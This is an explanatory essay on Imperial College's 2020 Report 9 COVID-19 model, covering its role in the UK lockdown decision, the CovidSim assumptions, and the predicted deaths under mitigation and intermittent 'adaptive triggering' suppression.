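# Imperial College's 2020 intermittent suppression model for COVID-19: its predicted deaths, its assumptions and the mortality costs it left out

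## What was the Imperial report, and what part did it play in the lockdown decision?

On 16 March 2020, a week before the United Kingdom entered its first COVID-19 lockdown, a team of epidemiologists at Imperial College London published a twenty-page paper on how Great Britain and the United States might control the epidemic until a vaccine arrived. The paper, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* by Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), was the ninth in the team's series on the new virus and is best known as Report 9.

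The authors simulated the spread of the virus under different packages of restrictions. In one set of runs, the government switches social distancing and school closure on when weekly COVID-19 admissions to intensive care pass a set level and off once they have fallen far enough, repeating this for two years. The authors called this form of intermittent suppression "adaptive triggering". Depending on the assumptions, predicted deaths in Great Britain ranged from 5,600 to 120,000 under this strategy, compared with 410,000 to 550,000 if nobody did anything.

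On those numbers the case for the policy looks very strong. Critics object that no country could repeatedly open and close its schools and social life for two years. They also object that the simulation counted only deaths from the virus, so the comparison leaves out any deaths the restrictions caused, for instance through missed medical care. Toby Green, a critic quoted in The European Conservative on the public inquiry's first report, wrote that Britain had resorted to lockdown "on no evidence-base, where the risks were not fully assessed". The Imperial authors did not claim to know whether people would go along with such a policy, and wrote that it was "not at all certain that suppression will succeed long term".

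### The terms

An epidemic's reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects at a given time. The epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. If 1,000 infected people pass the virus to 1,300 others, R is 1.3. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the value of R when nobody is immune and nobody has changed their behaviour. Ferguson and colleagues took 2.4 as their central figure for R0. To get R down to 1, a government must prevent a share 1 − 1/R0 of the infections that would otherwise happen, which is half if R0 is 2, about 58% if it is 2.4 and three quarters if it is 4.

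The infection fatality ratio, or IFR, is the share of all infected people, diagnosed or not, who die of the infection. Report 9 put it at 0.9% for Great Britain, or nine deaths for every 1,000 infections.

Restrictions, which epidemiologists call non-pharmaceutical interventions, are measures other than drugs and vaccines that reduce contact between people, such as isolating the sick or closing schools. Suppression means restrictions strong enough to push R below 1. With R at 0.8, 1,000 infections lead to 800 more, then 640, and the epidemic shrinks for as long as the restrictions hold. Mitigation means restrictions that lower R but leave it above 1, say at 1.5. The virus still spreads through the population, but more slowly and with a lower peak, until enough people are immune for it to decline by itself. Under suppression, most people never catch the virus and so don't become immune, which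 means infections climb again when the restrictions end. The Imperial researchers therefore tied the policy to the arrival of a vaccine, which they thought might take 18 months or more.

Surge capacity is the greatest number of intensive care beds that hospitals could make available in an emergency. The report put this at about 5,000 for Great Britain. Even under the best mitigation package it examined, it projected peak demand of about eight times that number.

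The death figures in Report 9 are scenarios, which calculate what would follow if stated conditions held, rather than forecasts of what will happen. In *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, his evidence to the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, Ferguson (2023) gave "What will daily COVID-19 cases be in a week?" as a question that calls for a forecast, and "What would ICU admissions be if new NPIs were introduced next month?" as one that calls for a scenario. Forecasts of an epidemic are rarely much use beyond a few weeks. Report 9 did not make this distinction clear to readers, since it repeatedly used "we predict" or "we would predict", including for the 510,000 deaths it calculated for an epidemic that nobody tried to stop.

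### Who wrote it, and for whom

Neil Ferguson, the first of the 31 people who signed the paper, is a mathematical epidemiologist who has advised British governments on epidemics since the 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak. He directed the MRC Centre for Global Infectious Disease Analysis, a research centre at Imperial with more than 150 staff and students by 2020. The centre began work on the new virus on 13 January. Five people contributed to its first estimate of the size of the outbreak in Wuhan, and by mid-March about 80 were working on COVID-19. Ferguson had used the simulation program, later named CovidSim, in the 2000s to study how to contain and mitigate an influenza pandemic. In early 2020 the team added hospital and intensive care patients to it.

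The audience for this work was the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the committee of scientists and officials that the British government convenes in a crisis. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, co-chaired it. A subgroup of epidemic modellers, SPI-M-O, reported its conclusions to SAGE. As a check, it normally put each question to three or more university teams with separately built models. Besides Imperial's, the most important team here was from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. Ferguson sat on both SAGE and SPI-M-O. He says he had no meeting or discussion with a minister during the pandemic.

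SAGE had received most of Report 9's mitigation results before the report was published. In the week of 9 March, the government came under growing public pressure to release the modelling, and the team wrote the paper between 12 and 16 March. Ferguson calls its aim "primarily pedagogical": to explain the difference between mitigation and suppression, and to show that any policy leaving R above 1 would overwhelm hospitals.

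### From flattening the peak to suppression

This account of February and March 2020 relies mostly on Ferguson's statement. He wrote it three years later and has an obvious stake in how his part is seen, but he attached 384 exhibits, many of them emails from the time, so the dates are more reliable than the motives he describes.

Before 2020 nobody in Britain had planned to suppress a pandemic for months on end. Planners were thinking of influenza, and wanted to delay and lower the peak while society carried on as normally as possible. Ferguson cannot recall any discussion of long-term suppression with public health officials in Britain or the United States. Requests to the modellers had the same aims. On 29 January Whitty asked what might "delay the upswing of an epidemic", and in the first half of February SPI-M-O wrote papers for SAGE on school closure, mass gatherings and masks, all about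 moving or lowering the peak.

By the third week of February, falling case numbers in China had persuaded Ferguson that severe restrictions could bring R below 1. On 25 February his team gave SAGE a paper that combined school closure, isolation of cases, quarantine of their households and general social distancing, each lasting six months. Some of the combinations amounted to suppression, though nobody called them that yet. The team warned that if the restrictions worked too well, the epidemic would arrive after they ended. Whitty immediately responded that a wave pushed into autumn or winter might do more damage, because the National Health Service (NHS) is busiest then. For the next two weeks SAGE therefore asked for packages that would flatten the curve without a second peak. The early modelling favoured mitigation because the modellers were answering the question that SAGE had put to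 them.

The government and its advisers were slower to accept the likely death toll. The Imperial team had an estimate of the IFR by 10 February, but SAGE took until the end of the month to accept 1% as a planning figure and until 10 March to sign off the full set of assumptions. The figure then went into the "reasonable worst case", the most severe outcome that planners consider plausible enough to prepare for. Ferguson thought 1% was likely, and suspects that the label helped people in government to believe that things would turn out better. According to the BBC's *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*, Graham Medley, another modeller on SAGE, told the Inquiry that it was clear as early as February that the NHS would be overwhelmed, and that civil servants would have known of the concern.

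On 10 March Ferguson asked the Downing Street officials at SAGE whether they knew what an epidemic with 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. He then emailed Ben Warner, a data specialist in the prime minister's office. He wrote that shutdowns might prove worse than the disease, but that the worst outcome would be to choose mitigation, find its toll unacceptable and have to change policy in the middle of a national crisis, which is broadly what happened over the following fortnight.

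The turning point was the SAGE meeting on Friday 13 March. Ferguson asked NHS England's representatives whether hospitals could cope with any of the mitigation scenarios, even after every possible expansion of beds. They said no, which he had never heard them say on the record before. Around the same time, reports from Italy and from British hospitals led his team to double the share of hospital patients it expected to need intensive care, from 15% to 30%. David Halpern, who ran the government's Behavioural Insights Team, remembered the meeting as the point when the "penny dropped", as the Jersey Evening Post reported in *No 10 adviser penned graphic note on UK's readiness for Covid* (2023). The minutes record, in much milder terms, a risk that the planned measures would not reduce demand enough. The one new measure SAGE wanted at once was isolation for the whole household of anyone with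 symptoms.

John Edmunds of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine had brought his own paper on episodic lockdowns to the same meeting, so in March 2020 more than one institution was considering switching restrictions on and off.

On 14 March the government's science office asked the Imperial team for a simple set of slides comparing hospital demand under mitigation and under suppression. Ferguson sent them that day and believes senior ministers saw them the next morning. On 16 March SAGE received Report 9 and shifted towards rapid, more intensive restrictions, and the government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact. The team published the report at 5 p.m. that day. On 18 March ministers announced that English schools would close to most pupils, and on 23 March the government ordered people to stay at home.

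### Did the report cause the lockdown?

According to Ferguson, the government had in substance decided on 15 March to lock down, and many European governments had decided earlier still. A popular version instead has ministers shutting the country after reading a prediction of half a million deaths on 16 March.

His account may be self-serving, but messages from that weekend support it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) collected a WhatsApp exchange of 14 March from a group that included Boris Johnson, the prime minister. In it his chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, argued that the government had to act two or three weeks before the NHS reached breaking point to keep it from being overwhelmed, because patients already infected would keep arriving. Whitty broadly agreed. The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* reproduces a message of Sunday 15 March in which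 Cummings told Johnson that Vallance was "on board" with a "Plan B" of doing whatever was needed to stop the NHS collapsing. The Imperial paper had not yet been published.

Report 9 said that countries at an earlier stage of their epidemic, "such as the UK", would need to adopt suppression "imminently", which reads like advice to a government that had not yet decided. That could still fit with a decision on the 15th if ministers settled only on a direction that day, with the measures still to come. Whitty, giving evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), described a "process of sort of negotiation" within Downing Street during those days over what the scientists' warnings meant.

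Publishing the report did not cause the change of policy, but the modelling behind it played a part. The slides of 14 March came from the same team, and on 15 March Ferguson was already using results from the unpublished paper to tell Whitty and Vallance how severe the restrictions must be to keep within surge capacity. NHS England's "no" was a response to patient numbers that Imperial and the London School had calculated. SAGE would probably have heard much the same without Imperial, since the London School's simpler model gave very similar results. Public release may have made it hard for any minister to go back to mitigation. This is a guess, but I think a reasonable one.

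The claim is weaker still if "lockdown" means the order of 23 March, because Report 9 contains no such policy. Its strictest package would keep people with symptoms and their households at home, close schools and most universities, and cut contacts by 75% outside home, school and work but by only 25% at work. The report mentions a complete lockdown once, as a further step that would also stop people going to work. It does not discuss whether distancing should be voluntary or compulsory. As Ferguson says, the package was closer to what the government introduced between 16 and 20 March.

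Fresh data then led the government to issue a legal order. SAGE concluded on 23 March that the epidemic was growing faster than it had thought, with infections doubling every three to five days. At a doubling time of four days, waiting a week multiplies infections more than threefold. Members generally agreed that more measures were needed, above all in London. Imperial presented no new work at that meeting, but Report 9 is still part of the background. It had made the public case for keeping R below 1, and a government that has accepted that aim will adopt stricter measures when milder ones seem to be failing. Ferguson believes that scientists should not campaign for policies, but he concedes that the report's best-known conclusion, that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time", clearly proposed one.

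### What the Covid Inquiry concluded

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry is a statutory investigation led by Heather Hallett, a retired judge. Its *Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report* (Hallett, 2025), published on 20 November 2025, covers political decision-making. Hallett found that the advisory measures of 16 March 2020 came too late and that a mandatory lockdown was inevitable by then. She concluded that the lockdown should have begun about a week earlier, and the Inquiry estimated that the delay led to 23,000 avoidable deaths.

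She rejected the view that the governments of the UK were wrong to impose a lockdown at all. Her report, as quoted in the British Medical Association's magazine, The Doctor, says that each of them "received clear and compelling advice to do so". According to the Inquiry's press release, which the local news site NEN reprinted in *COVID verdict*, the loss of life would have been unacceptable without a lockdown.

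Hallett defended the lockdown order only as the right response to a situation the four governments had created through delay. She told reporters that the Inquiry "does not advocate for national lockdowns, far from it" (GB News, *'Draconian' lockdowns could have been avoided entirely, damning Covid inquiry report finds*), and held that the country might have avoided the mandatory lockdown if the restrictions of 16 March had come earlier, when there were fewer cases. The BBC reported that Whitty had not wanted Britain to be the first country to abandon containment, the attempt to stop the virus from establishing itself, and that Hallett called this the wrong approach. The account of Whitty's position matches Ferguson's tentative memory of early March.

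A critic in UnHerd (2025) complained that the Inquiry had refused even to consider peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduced deaths. The complaint has some force against the claim that the lockdowns saved lives, but less against the finding about advice, because ministers in March 2020 had to act on what their advisers could tell them that week. On 19 February 2026 the head of the Office for Statistics Regulation wrote to the Inquiry to criticise its handling of modelling. In his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary acknowledged the regulator's concern that the report had conveyed "too great a level of certainty" about modelled results, and noted that the regulator was not disputing the report's conclusions on the timing of lockdowns.

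Hallett also found that none of the four governments had a strategy for when or how to leave lockdown. In theory, intermittent suppression was such a strategy.

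## How did the model turn infections into deaths?

Every death toll in Report 9, including the range for intermittent suppression, depends on how many people of each age catch the virus and what share of them die. Ferguson and colleagues used CovidSim to estimate the number of infections, but set the infection fatality rates in advance, mainly from data on the outbreak in China. In the model, a restriction can therefore save lives only by preventing infections or shifting them towards younger people.

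### A simulated country

CovidSim is an individual-based model: it tracks each simulated person separately instead of keeping running totals of the healthy, the infected and the recovered. The team divided Great Britain into squares one kilometre across and filled them with simulated people according to data on where the real population lives. Household sizes and ages came from the census. The program then assigned each person to a household and to a school, university or workplace, using data on average class sizes, staff numbers, workplace sizes and commuting distances.

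The virus can spread when a simulated carrier meets someone who has not yet had it. The chance of transmission depends on how long and how close the contact is and on the stage of the carrier's illness (Rice, Wynne and colleagues, 2020, *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*). The Imperial team set up the contacts so that roughly a third of transmission happens within households, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third in the wider community, where people meet at random but are more likely to meet those nearby.

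This split matches surveys of whom people meet in daily life. But in March 2020 nobody had good measurements of where the new virus spread, and Ferguson says his team assumed that the relative risks in different settings would resemble those for influenza and other respiratory viruses. The team also gave schools twice as many contacts per head as other places, to match how many children had caught influenza in past pandemics. It assumed that children catch the new virus as easily as adults, which turned out to be wrong for younger children.

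A simulated person develops symptoms 5.1 days after infection on average and becomes infectious 12 hours before that. The third of infected people who never develop symptoms become infectious after 4.6 days and are a third less infectious than the others. The generation time, which is the average gap between a person's infection and the infections that person causes, is 6.5 days. At an R0 of 2.4, 100 infections early in the epidemic lead to 240 new infections in the first generation, 576 in the second and about 1,380 in the third, all within three weeks. The team took 2.4 from the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan and also ran the model with values from 2.0 to 2.6. Infections double every 5 days at an R0 of 2.0 and every 3.8 days at 2.6.

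Because people differ greatly in how many others they infect, the team drew each person's infectiousness from a gamma distribution, a skewed curve that puts most people near zero and a few very high. With the shape they chose, the most infectious fifth of carriers cause about four fifths of transmission. Anyone who recovers is immune for the rest of the simulation.

The team started the simulated epidemic by introducing infections from early January at a rate that doubled every five days, and adjusted the rate until the simulated deaths matched the 20 that Great Britain had recorded by 14 March. This adjustment sets the epidemic's timing. If nobody intervenes, starting two weeks earlier moves the peak two weeks earlier but barely changes how many people are infected. The starting date matters much more for suppression, because the number of people already infected when restrictions begin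 largely determines how many die in the first wave.

### From infection to death

To estimate the IFR, the Imperial team needed to know how many people in Wuhan had caught the virus, since the official count missed most mild cases. Between 29 January and 8 February 2020, twelve flights took foreign citizens home from the city, and the receiving countries tested everyone on board, with or without symptoms. From the share who tested positive, the team estimated that about 1% of Wuhan's population was infected at the peak in late January. Assuming that an infected person tests positive for 14 days, it calculated that official counts included only about one infection in 19 (range one in 10 to one in 35). The team had estimated that 18% of detected cases in China died, and adjusting for the missed infections gave a first IFR estimate of 0.8% to 0.9%.

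With more data, the IFR estimate for China had settled at 0.7% by early March. Great Britain has an older population, so the team raised it to 0.9%, with an uncertainty range of 0.4% to 1.4%. If people test positive for less than the assumed 14 days, the same 1% positive rate among passengers implies more infections in Wuhan and a lower IFR.

The team assumed that 4.4% of infected people need a hospital bed, that 30% of those need critical care and that half of the critical care patients die. Out of every 100,000 infections, then, 4,400 people go to hospital, 1,320 of them need critical care and 660 of those die. The IFR of 0.9% gives 900 deaths in total, and the other 240 come from the 3,080 hospital patients who never need critical care, about 8% of whom die.

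Nobody had measured the 8%, and the team chose death rates outside critical care, varying with age, so that total deaths would match the IFR it had already estimated. The hospital figures therefore determine the predicted demand for beds, and the IFR determines the predicted deaths. If the 30% were wrong, predicted demand for intensive care would change but predicted deaths would not.

The hospital inputs changed considerably in the two weeks before publication. On 1 March, a meeting of modellers, clinicians and NHS planners agreed that 8% of infections would need hospital care in the reasonable worst case. The team had earlier assumed that 15% of hospital patients would need intensive care, which works out to 1.2% of infected people. The final figures of 4.4% and 30% give 1.32%. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that earlier planning estimates had assumed half the intensive care demand. That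 fits the rise from 15% to 30% but leaves out the fall from 8% to 4.4%. On these numbers, the planners had agreed to nearly the same intensive care burden per infection two weeks before the government changed course.

Averages over the whole population hide very large differences by age. These are the values in Report 9:

| Age | Symptomatic cases needing hospital | Hospital patients needing critical care | Infection fatality ratio |
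|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 0.002% |
| 10–19 | 0.3% | 5.0% | 0.006% |
| 20–29 | 1.2% | 5.0% | 0.03% |
| 30–39 | 3.2% | 5.0% | 0.08% |
| 40–49 | 4.9% | 6.3% | 0.15% |
| 50–59 | 10.2% | 12.2% | 0.60% |
| 60–69 | 16.6% | 27.4% | 2.2% |
| 70–79 | 24.3% | 43.2% | 5.1% |
| 80 and over | 27.3% | 70.9% | 9.3% |

The hospital column covers only people with symptoms, so its values are higher than they would be as shares of all infections. Fewer than one in 1,000 infected people in their thirties would die, compared with 51 in 1,000 in their seventies. An 80-year-old's risk is more than 4,000 times that of a small child, so the number of deaths depends about as much on the ages of the people infected as on how many are infected.

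### The epidemic that nobody tries to stop

As a baseline, the team ran the model with no restrictions and no change in behaviour, which they called unlikely. Deaths peak after about three months. By the end of the epidemic, 81% of people have caught the virus, and about 510,000 have died in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

Great Britain has about 65 million people, and 81% of them is 52.7 million infections. At an IFR of 0.9%, that gives about 475,000 deaths, some 35,000 or 7% fewer than the model's 510,000. Ferguson and colleagues do not explain the difference. With the same number of infections, the IFR would have to be 0.97% to reach the model's total. Ferguson later gave the same calculation in round numbers, with 80% infected and an IFR of 0.9% to 1% producing about half a million deaths. He notes that deaths scale directly with the IFR, so an IFR of 0.1% would have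 meant only 50,000 deaths and made flattening the curve a more realistic policy.

The 81% can also be checked, against a short equation that epidemiologists use for the final size of an epidemic. Let z be the share of the population that has caught the virus by the end. Each infected person makes, on average, R0 contacts close enough to pass it on. Spread over the whole population, that comes to R0 × z such contacts per head. If they fall on people at random, the chance that a given person receives none of them is exp(−R0 z), where exp is the exponential function. The people who receive none are the ones who never catch the virus, and they make up 1 − z of the population. So 1 − z = exp(−R0 z), or

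z = 1 − exp(−R0 z).

Because z appears on both sides, we solve the equation by repeated guessing. With R0 at 2.4, a guess of 0.80 gives 0.85, which in turn gives 0.87, and the answer settles at 0.88. The equation predicts that 88% of people catch the virus, seven percentage points more than CovidSim's 81%. Eubank, Eckstrand and colleagues (2020), in *Commentary on Ferguson, et al., “Impact of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions”*, rearrange the equation as R0 = −ln(1 − z)/z, which gives an R0 of only about 2.05 for CovidSim's 81%.

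Both figures are far above 58%, the share of people who must be immune to hold R at 1 when R0 is 2.4. An uncontrolled epidemic overshoots this threshold because huge numbers of people are infectious when it gets there. Each of them then infects fewer than one other person on average, so the epidemic shrinks, but it infects a great many more people before it ends.

In the equation, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. In CovidSim, people live in households and go to particular schools and workplaces, so a carrier's contacts have often already had the virus, and some people have few contacts. Uneven mixing usually lowers the total number infected, which may be why CovidSim gives a lower figure of 81%, though the team did not break down the difference. Variation in infectiousness has little effect on the final size of a large epidemic, which depends on the average number of infections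 each carrier causes.

Comparing CovidSim with a separately built model gives some idea of which results depend on CovidSim's detail. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases* (Davies, Kucharski and colleagues, 2020) describes the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine's compartmental model, which moves groups of people, sorted by age and county, between states such as susceptible, infectious and recovered, and has no individual households. With an average R0 of 2.7, an unmitigated epidemic in this model infected 85% of the UK population, again below the 92% from the simple equation. The model's central estimate of deaths was 350,000, a good deal lower than Imperial's. Nearly all of that gap comes from the London School's lower IFR of 0.63%. At Imperial's 0.9%, the same infections would have produced about 500,000 deaths.

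The two models also predict similar peak demand for intensive care beds, about 180,000 in CovidSim and 200,000 in the London School's model. CovidSim's figure is more than 30 times what Great Britain could provide. Eubank and colleagues, who had used individual-based models themselves, expected the Imperial model's general conclusions to resemble those of a simple compartmental one. Ferguson agrees that a simpler model would have made the report's main point just as well. He used CovidSim because SAGE had already seen results from it, and because a program with explicit households and schools can simulate household quarantine and school closure directly.

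Neither model includes deaths caused by a shortage of beds. The estimate of 510,000 deaths is based on every patient getting the same care at the peak as in a quiet week. Under the report's severity estimates, if everyone who needed critical care died and the death rate on ordinary wards stayed the same, the IFR would rise from 0.9% to 1.56%. It could be higher still if ordinary wards failed as well. Ferguson's team left the effect out because adding it would have required more guesswork and the totals were already very large. On the report's own inputs, 510,000 is therefore probably too low for an epidemic in which people carry on as normal and hospitals are overwhelmed.

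### The five restrictions

Restrictions in CovidSim change how often simulated people meet in each setting. Under case isolation, for example, when someone in a complying household develops symptoms, the program cuts their contacts outside the home by three quarters from the next day. Several restrictions also increase contacts within households, because people spend more time at home.

| Restriction | Who does what | Assumed change in contacts | Assumed compliance |
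|---|---|---|---|
| Case isolation | People with symptoms stay at home for 7 days | Outside the home down 75%; at home unchanged | 70% of households |
| Household quarantine | Everyone living with a person who has symptoms stays at home for 14 days | In the community down 75%; at home doubled | 50% of households |
| Distancing by the over-70s | People over 70 see fewer others | At work down 50%; other contacts down 75%; at home up 25% | 75% |
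| Distancing by everyone | All households cut social contacts | Outside home, school and work down 75%; at work down 25%; at school unchanged; at home up 25% | No separate rate; all households take part |
| School and university closure | All schools and three quarters of universities close | At home up 50% for students' families; in the community up 25% | Not applicable |

These percentages are mostly judgements. In its 25 February paper for SAGE, which used several of the same values, the team warned that reliable estimates existed only for school closure and wrote, "Plausible values have been selected." In Report 9 the team called the assumptions largely pessimistic, but Ferguson thought it optimistic to suppose that the over-70s could cut their contacts by 75% while everyone else carried on as normal, because so many of them depend on carers. He kept the figure to show that mitigation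 would overwhelm hospitals even if shielding the old worked well.

The team also tested a ban on mass gatherings and predicted that it would have little effect, because people spend much less time at such events than at home, at work or in places such as pubs. In an earlier paper, they had used a much broader definition that included pubs, restaurants and cinemas. They estimated that these accounted for about 5% of the time people spent outside home, school and work, and assumed that crowding tripled the risk, so closing all of them would cut transmission in that third of the model by 16%.

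### The best that mitigation could do

For mitigation, the team kept the restrictions in force for three months, or four for distancing by the over-70s. They started them when the total number of intensive care cases reached a set level, and tried levels from 100 to 3,000. The results for an R0 of 2.4, against about 180,000 beds and 510,000 deaths with no measures, were:

| Package | Peak intensive care beds | Total deaths |
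|---|---|---|
| School and university closure only | 156,000–161,000 | 498,000–501,000 |
| Case isolation only | 122,000 | 421,000 |
| Case isolation and household quarantine | 85,000 | 349,000 |
| Case isolation, household quarantine and distancing by everyone | 89,000–123,000 | 415,000–443,000 |
| Case isolation, household quarantine and distancing by the over-70s | 60,000–61,000 | 257,000–259,000 |
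| The same with school and university closure | 35,000–57,000 | 347,000–363,000 |

In the model, the best package for saving lives combined case isolation, household quarantine and distancing by the over-70s. It halved deaths to about 250,000 and cut peak demand for intensive care by two thirds.

It is hard for short-lived restrictions to lower deaths further because R returns towards 2.4 for anyone still susceptible once they end, and the epidemic starts again unless about 58% of people are already immune. If infections were spread across the ages as in the unmitigated epidemic, infecting 58% of 65 million people at an IFR of 0.9% would cause roughly 340,000 deaths. The figure for case isolation with household quarantine is close to that, at 349,000. Distancing by the over-70s brings deaths below it because more of the infections needed for immunity then occur in people who are unlikely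 to die.

Hospitals would still have been overwhelmed. The text of Report 9 puts peak demand for intensive care at eight times surge capacity, but in the team's appendix the 60,000 beds needed are twelve times the 5,000 or so available. Elsewhere the team links the factor of eight to "the more optimistic scenario for critical care requirements", which may explain the difference, but without giving separate figures for that scenario. By either figure, most patients who needed an intensive care bed at the peak would not have had one. The estimate of 250,000 deaths again assumes that everyone receives treatment.

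In the last row of the table, adding school and university closure to the best package reduces the peak but raises deaths by about 100,000. (The released input file for this package does not include universities.) Adding distancing by everyone to case isolation and household quarantine has a similar effect. Rice and colleagues reran these scenarios and found that deaths rise because of when the measures end. Closing schools reduces infections so much for three months that few young people catch the virus. When schools reopen, cases rise among the young. The virus is still circulating widely when the over-70s stop distancing, a month after the other measures end, and it reaches the people most likely to die of it. In CovidSim, restrictions strong enough to stop the first wave saved more lives than the best mitigation package only if the government kept them, or was ready to bring them back,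 until a vaccine arrived.

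## How was intermittent suppression meant to work, and how many deaths did it predict?

Report 9 put the wait for a vaccine at 18 months or more. In the week of 9 March 2020, Ferguson began to model how often a government could reopen schools and let social life resume during that wait. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he focused on two thresholds of hospital demand, one for bringing in intensive restrictions and one for lifting them. The team published this work only days after he began it.

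### The rule

In CovidSim, the policy is a short procedure for the whole of Great Britain:

1. Start case isolation and household quarantine in late March 2020 and keep them going throughout.
2. Every week, count the COVID-19 cases newly diagnosed in intensive care.
3. When the count rises above the "on" trigger, start social distancing by everyone and close schools and universities.
4. When the count falls below the "off" trigger, lift distancing and reopen schools and universities.
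5. Go back to step 2, and stop after two years.

Ferguson and colleagues modelled restrictions that began when weekly intensive care cases reached an "on" trigger of 60, 100, 200, 300 or 400. In their main results, the "off" trigger was a quarter of the "on" trigger, so a government that closed schools at 100 cases would reopen them at 25. They used intensive care cases because hospitals were likely to test nearly all of these patients, while the count of milder cases depended on who could get a test.

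New restrictions take two to three weeks to affect hospital numbers, so weekly intensive care admissions rise far past the trigger. On the report's estimates, about 1.3% of infections need critical care, so 100 new intensive care patients in a week correspond to some 7,600 infections, most of them already weeks old. Infections have kept growing since then, and at an R0 of 2.0 they double every five days, which is a sevenfold rise in two weeks. With an R0 of 2.2, an on trigger of 100 and all the restrictions in use, demand for intensive care peaks at 1,600 beds. The model gives each patient ten days in intensive care, so that peak means roughly 1,100 admissions a week, or eleven times the trigger.

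The paper illustrates the policy with a graph of this scenario, but with an off trigger of 50. Intensive care cases rise and fall repeatedly, and distancing and closure are in force about two thirds of the time. MIT Technology Review's *This is what it will take to get us back outside* (2020) described this as roughly two months on and one month off. Over two years, that comes to about eight closures lasting 16 months in total. The London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine's model produced a similar saw-toothed curve, as Roger Highfield noted in *Coronavirus*, his Science Museum guide to exit strategies.

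### The predicted deaths

The team ran the procedure for three packages: all four restrictions, all but household quarantine, and all but school and university closure. Each package went through the five on triggers and four values of R0, which makes 60 combinations. These are results for the central R0 of 2.4, at which an epidemic with no measures kills 510,000:

| On trigger (weekly intensive care cases) | Deaths, all four | Deaths, no household quarantine | Deaths, no school closure | Time in force, all four | Time in force, no household quarantine | Time in force, no school closure |
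|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8,700 | 12,000 | 85,000 | 78% | 89% | 87% |
| 100 | 13,000 | 19,000 | 87,000 | 77% | 88% | 83% |
| 200 | 24,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 | 74% | 82% | 77% |
| 400 | 39,000 | 53,000 | 98,000 | 71% | 81% | 68% |

"Time in force" is the share of the period after the policy starts during which general distancing applies. Across all four values of R0, from 2.0 to 2.6, the results run as follows:

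| Package | Deaths in two years | Time in force | Peak intensive care beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four restrictions | 5,600–48,000 | 55–85% | 920–5,600 |
| No household quarantine | 6,400–71,000 | 63–94% | 930–7,100 |
| No school closure | 44,000–120,000 | 56–96% | 3,300–17,000 |
| No measures at all | 410,000–550,000 | – | 130,000–230,000 |

The range of 5,600 to 120,000 deaths therefore reflects different policies as well as uncertainty about the virus. The lowest figure assumes all four restrictions, the lowest trigger and an R0 of 2.0, while the highest assumes that schools stay open and R0 is 2.6. With all four restrictions and a trigger of 100, the range is much narrower, from 8,300 deaths at an R0 of 2.0 to 16,000 at 2.6.

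School closure makes far more difference than household quarantine. At an R0 of 2.4 and a trigger of 60, dropping quarantine raises deaths from 8,700 to 12,000, while dropping school closure raises them to 85,000. Under mitigation, closing schools had increased deaths because the epidemic came back once they reopened. Under intermittent suppression, the government closes schools again each time cases climb, so the infections this prevents stay prevented while the policy lasts. The size of school closure's effect depends on the model's mistaken assumption about how easily younger children catch the virus.

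The policy also fails to protect hospitals if schools stay open. Peak demand then exceeds the surge capacity of about 5,000 beds in every run with an R0 of 2.2 or more. At an R0 of 2.6 it reaches 15,000 to 17,000 beds, so the predicted deaths, which assume treatment for everyone, are again too low. With all four restrictions, demand exceeds 5,000 beds only when both the trigger and R0 are at their highest. Because R0 might have been 2.6, the team advised acting before intensive care admissions passed 200 a week.

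### Why the restrictions are on for most of the time

*Preemptive periodic epidemic control reduces life and healthcare system costs* (De Nicolao, Colaneri and colleagues, 2021) gives a short calculation for any policy that alternates between strict and loose periods. It shows why the restrictions must be in force for so much of the two years.

Call the reproduction number R_on while the restrictions are in force and R_off between closures, and let f be the share of time in force. Infections grow during the open periods and shrink during the closures. They return to where they started at the end of each cycle only if R averages 1 over the cycle:

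f × R_on + (1 − f) × R_off = 1

Solving for f gives

f = (R_off − 1) / (R_off − R_on).

If R is 1.6 between closures, when only the sick and their households stay at home, and 0.8 during them, then f is 0.6 divided by 0.8, or 75%. R is 0.6 above the break-even level of 1 in the open periods but only 0.2 below it in the closures, so it takes three closed weeks to offset each open week.

The values 1.6 and 0.8 are illustrative, but they give results close to CovidSim's. If both are scaled in proportion to R0, the formula gives 50%, 64%, 75% and 85% for R0 values of 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6. With all four restrictions and a trigger of 100, CovidSim gives 61%, 66%, 77% and 84%. The two differ by 11 percentage points at an R0 of 2.0 and by at most 2 at the other values. Averaging R is exact only in a simple model where the epidemic's growth rate is proportional to R − 1. If everyone passed on the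 virus exactly 6.5 days after catching it, the growth factors would have to multiply to 1 instead, and the same two values would give 68%.

The share of time that closures must be in force depends heavily on how well they work. With R_off still at 1.6, closures that cut R to 0.6 must be in force 60% of the time, and closures that cut it only to 0.9 must be in force 86% of the time. If R stays at 1 or above during closures, infections won't fall until immunity has built up. In its *Consensus view on behavioural and social interventions* (2020), dated the same day as Report 9, SPI-M-O also thought that the extent of the cut in contacts mattered more than the length of the control periods. It thought that alternating stricter and looser distancing "could plausibly be effective" at keeping critical care within capacity, and expected the policy to last at least most of a year, with at least half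 of the year under the stricter rules. By the formula, half the time is enough only if closures push R at least as far below 1 as the open periods let it rise above 1.

Case isolation and household quarantine hold R down between closures. Without them, R would go back to about 2.4 each time schools reopened. Even if closures still achieved 0.8, they would have to be in force 88% of the time by the same formula, instead of 75%. Keeping the sick and their households at home therefore roughly doubles the time that everyone else can spend without distancing.

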